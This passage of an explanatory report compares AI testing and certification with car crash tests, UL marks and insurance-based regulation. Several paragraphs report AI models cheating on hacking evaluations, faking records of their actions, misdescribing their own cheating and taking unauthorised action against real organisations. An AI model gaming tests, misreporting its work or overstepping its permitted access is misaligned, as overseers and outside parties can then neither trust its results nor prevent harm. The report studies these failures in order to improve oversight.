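| UL 3115 and AIUC-1 | No | No | Unproven | Partly | A little | Too new | Varies |

No case meets every condition. The crash-test programmes bought cars and published the failures. This worked mainly by embarrassing carmakers, and nobody had to require a good score. UL's mark mattered because insurers, building codes and shops made it hard to do business without it. UL didn't buy the products it tested or publish failures, but its inspectors kept visiting the factories after certification. Anyone could visit the websites TRUSTe certified, but TRUSTe seldom checked them, which shows that access alone achieves little.

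AI testing before release now resembles UL's arrangement more than the crash tests, because failures stay private and the American government has shown that it can take a product off the market. Unlike UL's standards, which manufacturers could read, the American framework is secret. Gray Swan's tracker works more like the crash tests. Both approaches depend on the test measuring the right thing, which is much harder to establish for an AI model than for a car.

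### Whether an AI test can predict harm

Engineers can use a crash test to draw conclusions about crashes they haven't tested. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is possible only because engineers have a causal theory, and that AI testers have none. Its simplified example is Newton's second law, force = mass × acceleration. If a car protects people in a crash at 50 km/h, it should also protect them in a slower crash, which involves less deceleration and therefore less force. Similarly, drug researchers use pharmacology to identify which traits, such as body weight, affect how a drug works, and therefore which patients to include in a trial.

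A large AI model learns statistical patterns from its training data, and nobody can fully explain why it gives a particular answer. Stanovsky and colleagues use an imaginary talking toy to show how this can mislead a regulator. The regulator gives the toy three dangerous requests and three harmless ones, and it refuses only the dangerous ones. But all three dangerous requests contain the word "help", and the toy may have learned to refuse any request with that word. It would then refuse to help with homework, but would explain how to build a bomb to a child who left the word out. Some real models have made this kind of mistake, tending to answer yes to any question containing "Do you see a".

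Stanovsky and colleagues argue that even a much larger test based on what users really ask may not measure the intended behaviour. They expect developers to keep adjusting their models until they pass, so the models may learn the quirks of the test instead. They add that this has happened even with hidden tests. They would therefore require human oversight of AI in high-risk uses, however well a model scores, and put warning labels on AI in other uses.

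This is a persuasive argument against guarantees, but it overstates how much theory helped with cars. Engineers can't tell from Newton's law alone how a car will do in a different kind of crash, as BMW found when the insurers started testing the corner of the 3 series. Kahane, and later Lie and Tingvall, compared scores with real injuries and deaths because nobody could deduce the relation from physics. Doctors don't always know why a drug works, either. In *Certified Uncertain*, an essay against AI licensing written for the Committee for Justice, an American advocacy group, Jeffrey Depp points out that the evidence from using such a drug still has value.

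Testers can use statistics to support a limited claim without a theory of how the model works. Suppose they draw 3,000 conversations at random from real use and find no harmful answers. They can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, because at that rate they would have had only a 5% chance of finding none (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). But if the model has ten million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean 10,000 harmful answers daily. The estimate also applies only to the kind of conversation the testers sampled, not to an attacker who tries hundreds of phrasings to get past the safeguards.

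Tests give stronger evidence when they find an ability or a weakness than when they don't. If a model breaks into a simulated network by permitted means, it has that ability. If testers get past its safeguards, an attacker might too. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. That result sets only a minimum for what Kimi K3 can do, because someone with better tools or more patience might get more out of it.

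A test that finds a dangerous ability in an AI model does not establish that the ability would lead to harm. Elliot Jones, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, said in the podcast *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing* (Frazier, Jones and Patja, 2024) that a quiz can show that a model has stored dangerous knowledge, but not whether somebody could use it to cause mass casualties. Hacking tests can come closer, because a model that attacks a realistic practice network does much the same work as it would in a real attack. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment for biological weapons.

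Jones also thought that testers could run something like a crash test on a system with one purpose, such as reading chest X-rays. A general-purpose model has no such purpose to test it against, since its developer doesn't know who will use it or for what. This favours certifying particular agents, as AIUC-1 does, over certifying the underlying model.

### Products that break the rules of the test

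An AI model can try to cheat on a test, unlike a car in a crash test. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had examined for cheating tried to break the rules of its hacking tests some of the time. The models had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated system, but they sometimes searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems that were off limits. The five models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

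Volkswagen installed software to defeat the test. An AI model can cheat without its developer intending it, so the threat of punishment may not be enough to prevent cheating. The institute found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thinks that training methods matter a good deal, which gives some hope that developers can reduce the problem. Asking the models about their own cheating is not much use, since their answers described it as wrong less than half the time.

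The effect of undetected cheating on a test result depends on what the test is for. In a test of dangerous abilities, it makes a model look more capable than it is, so the error is on the side of caution. A test of good behaviour is more vulnerable, because a model that works out what the testers will check could look safer than it is. According to Depp, outside investigators who reviewed transcripts after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face found that about 7% contained some faked records of the agents' actions.

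Careful testers can still get useful results. AISI has people review the transcripts behind its published capability tests and says that, to its knowledge, no model has got away with cheating in the results it reports. But cheating badly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and careful work is slow. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent six days on site, received about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and still reached only preliminary conclusions.

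An AI test can also harm people outside the test, so testers have to weigh realism against the safety of strangers, which crash laboratories never had to do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking evaluation in July 2026. The institute runs these tests with open internet access and some safety filters switched off to find out what the models can do.

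### Who is harmed and who pays

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow of LawAI, thinks UL can safely take manufacturers' money because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt. Someone buying a heater, for example, wants honest safety tests, which gives the manufacturer a reason to pay for them. But AI can harm people who never chose to use it. If a model escapes control and attacks an unrelated company, the developer's customers may lose nothing, so they have little reason to pay more for a safer model.

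Weil expects competition among independent verification organisations (IVOs) to weaken verification. A developer that picks and pays its verifier can shop for a lenient one, as issuers of securities did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. If a pass also protects the developer in court, the developer has reason to do only what is needed to pass. A government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but it would need the expertise to judge their work, and the lack of that expertise was a main reason for using private verifiers.

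Weil's explanation of UL overstates the role of buyers, because most of the pressure on manufacturers came from others. Yet this strengthens his main argument. If buyers put little pressure on manufacturers when their own homes were at risk, they will probably put even less on AI developers when the risk falls on other people.

Weil's alternative is to make developers carry liability insurance. Insurers would want an accurate assessment of the risk, because they would lose money on claims if they underestimated it and lose the client if they overestimated it. They could hire independent testers to make the assessment. Weil's model is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by insurers that pay when cars injure people. His scheme would put more direct pressure on AI developers than car insurance puts on carmakers, because car insurers cover drivers. It could also be less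 public, because an insurer can charge a careful developer less without anyone else learning why. Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

Insurance does the least to prevent the largest disasters. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm, and could halve that chance by spending $1 billion a year. The precaution would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm a year, well above its cost. But the developer can lose only the $50 billion it has, so the precaution saves it just $0.25 billion a year. Now suppose the developer must also carry $100 billion of insurance, and the insurer sets the premium equal to expected claims. The precaution would cut the annual premium by $0.5 billion, raising the developer's total saving to $0.75 billion, which is still less than the precaution costs.

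Weil accepts this limit. For losses beyond what insurers can pay, he suggests making all the leading developers share the cost of a disaster that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. Courts could also award punitive damages after near misses. He adds that precautions that reduce ordinary claims, such as containing agents better, would also make catastrophes less likely. This is plausible for escaping agents but less convincing for a model that helps somebody make a weapon, because the insurer might see no smaller claims beforehand.

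Insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for its mistakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the start-up behind AIUC-1, so he has an interest in the answer, though the company didn't fund his article. He finds that insurers can do least to improve safety when a product harms the maker's own customers, since demand and reputation already give the maker some reason to be careful. They can do more about rare disasters that harm outsiders. He cites studies of pollution insurance, in which cover for small, frequent releases sometimes seemed to make matters worse, while cover for large risks, such as oil spills, seemed to improve safety.

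The insurance market has to reward prevention as well. If one insurer pays to make a client safer, a rival can take the benefit by offering that client a lower premium. Car insurers avoided this by funding a shared institute, but Trout considers such cooperation unusual. He also concludes that insurers price rare dangers fairly well once they have considered them, as with nuclear accidents. They suffered ruinous losses from dangers they had not considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

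Trout therefore expects little from a broad insurance requirement that covers many small harms up to about $100 million and lets the largest developers insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. He would limit the requirement to a few leading developers and to named catastrophes, demand at least $2 billion of cover, and ban self-insurance through subsidiaries. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell such a policy, so he suggests that the developers set up a jointly owned insurer or, failing that, that the government force insurance companies into a pool.

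Weil relies on competing insurers to price risk accurately, but Trout fears they would undercut one another and prefers a single specialist insurer. The history of car insurers fits Trout's view better, because they achieved the most by cooperating. However, if AI developers owned their insurer, they would be setting their own rules. Even $2 billion is also tiny compared with the losses that worry Weil, who cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

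AI losses may also arrive all at once, whereas fire insurers could expect major fires in Chicago and Boston to happen at different times. Rosanes (2026), in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, reports a warning from Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that losses can spread even among businesses that use different AI providers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal backstop for such losses and a national database of incidents, because insurers lack the data they need to set prices. It also recommends licensing IVOs, so insurance and independent verification can be used together.

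Supporters of IVOs have answers to Weil. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) limits the legal protection to cases where customers misuse a model. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* predicts that verifiers competing for business will create a "race to the top". Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls for licences and protections against conflicts of interest, and criticises OpenAI for proposing that developers hire their own auditors.

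Strict licensing of verifiers would help, but competition among them raises standards only if whoever chooses the verifier wants a strict one. For example, most websites that bought a privacy seal chose TRUSTe over the stricter BBBOnLine. An insurer that would have to pay for a mistake is more likely to choose a strict verifier than a developer in a hurry to release a model would be. Somebody would also have to oversee the verifiers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees American financial auditors.

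### Whether volunteers are enough

An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) complained in August that outsiders have no independent way to tell AI companies with excellent safety from mediocre ones. Gray Swan's tracker now helps with some kinds of model behaviour, but to learn what happens inside the companies, outsiders still depend on those that volunteer.

In their review of product testing, Brundage and colleagues find that commercial incentives can persuade many manufacturers to take part, but that "regulatory mandates have often been necessary to ensure full participation". New York's e-bikes and India's cheapest cars fit that finding. The review describes the European Union's CE mark as an effective mixture of self-declaration and outside checks. Manufacturers can themselves declare that ordinary products meet the rules if they test them, keep the evidence and accept legal responsibility.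 An accredited outside body must examine high-risk products, and authorities spot-check products on sale.

Companies that volunteer for testing may also suffer for it, because competitors with the same flaws can keep them hidden. Jones warned of this in 2024, before Anthropic took that risk by working with METR. Euro NCAP's first tests covered seven rival cars at once, so no carmaker looked bad merely for taking part.

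Fathom had promoted voluntary certification with UL as its precedent, but in June 2026 it argued that verification should be mandatory where the stakes are catastrophic, as with biological weapons or loss of control over AI. It would keep a voluntary scheme for ordinary harm to people and property. This is a considerable concession, though UL's mark was often compulsory in practice too.

Depp wants plenty of testing but opposes requiring a model to pass a government test before release. No finite set of tests can show how a changing system will behave with every user and every tool, so an official pass would give people false confidence. Large developers could bear the fixed costs more easily than start-ups, and might welcome rules that kept competitors out. Official approval could also stop injured people from suing. Depp gives the example of American drug law, under which a patient might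 be able to sue over the warning on a brand-name drug but not over the same warning on its generic equivalent.

He would have developers state what a system is safe for and under what conditions, support those claims with evidence, and retest it after every important change. Customers, insurers and competing auditors could challenge the claims, and courts would deal with any harm under existing law.

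European car law before 1998 is a good example of what Depp fears, because dangerous cars could pass its crash test. But a better test replaced it, and crash ratings continued to reward makers who did more than the law required. A legal minimum can be worth having if it keeps the worst products off the market, even if it doesn't prove that the others are safe, and the evidence best supports using crash ratings in much the same way. Depp's alternative relies heavily on customers and contracts, which do little for a stranger harmed by an AI agent. That person could sue, but might recover little if the harm exceeded what the developer could pay.

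Requiring tests doesn't guarantee that they are honest, however. Brundage and colleagues note that American regulators had let Boeing itself certify 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX before two crashes of the plane killed 346 people.

### Years for cars and months for models

Most of the historical programmes took years to change what companies sold.

| Case | What changed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's frontal test | From the first tested models to nearly all cars meeting the head and chest limits (1979–1993) | 14 years |
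| Insurers' small-overlap test | From the first grades to good grades for virtually every vehicle (2012–2023) | 11 years |
| Insurers' side test | From the first grades to good grades for every vehicle tested (2003–2010) | 7 years |
| E-bikes in New York | From UL's updated standard to compulsory certification (2016–2023) | Nearly 7 years |
| Euro NCAP | From the first results to the first five-star car (1997–2001) | 4 years 4 months |
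| Hoverboards | From UL's standard to the first certified board (2016) | 3 months |
| Anthropic's Fable models | From the release of Fable 5 to Gray Swan's ranking of Fable 5.2 (2026) | Under 6 months |

AI abilities also change quickly. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports a February 2026 estimate by UK AISI that the length of the hacking tasks AI models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that rate continued for the 52 months that Euro NCAP waited for its first five-star car, the tasks would become about 2,000 times as long. This result depends heavily on the rate, since the institute's earlier estimate of a doubling every eight months gives a factor of about 90. Even at the slower rate, testers would have to replace their hardest tasks several times.

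A car's structure changes little after it leaves the factory, so a Euro NCAP rating can remain valid for up to six years. AI models keep changing after release, and Ball observed in 2025 that developers were updating them almost weekly. Brundage and colleagues think that an audit can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions each finding depends on, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, periodically and again after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover the changes in between.

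Ball and Weil would both assess the company rather than the model, which avoids part of the problem. Weil points out that commercial liability insurance already works this way. Insurers sell cover a year at a time and adjust the premium when the client's business changes. A new training run could trigger a fresh assessment, while minor updates would fall under the existing policy. This suits insurers better than customers, who may want to know whether last week's update made a chatbot worse.

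Testers can work faster too. Fathom expects IVOs to keep revising their standards as the technology develops, and UL's hoverboard standard showed that a private body can respond to an emergency within weeks. Testers can run many copies of a model at once without destroying any, whereas each Euro NCAP rating uses up several cars. Some AI repairs are also quicker. Anthropic had a new filter for Fable 5 ready within three weeks of the government's order, while carmakers often needed years to redesign a car's structure.

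Checking the results is harder to speed up. AISI warns that pressure to keep pace with releases could leave evaluators too little time to verify their findings. Learning whether a good score means less harm takes even longer. Kahane published his study 15 years after the first American ratings, and Lie and Tingvall published theirs five years after the first European ones, because they had to wait for enough serious crashes. AI companies could collect evidence much sooner on frequent problems, such as agents deleting files. But a developer may replace a model many times before anyone knows whether its test scores predicted the risk of rare disasters.
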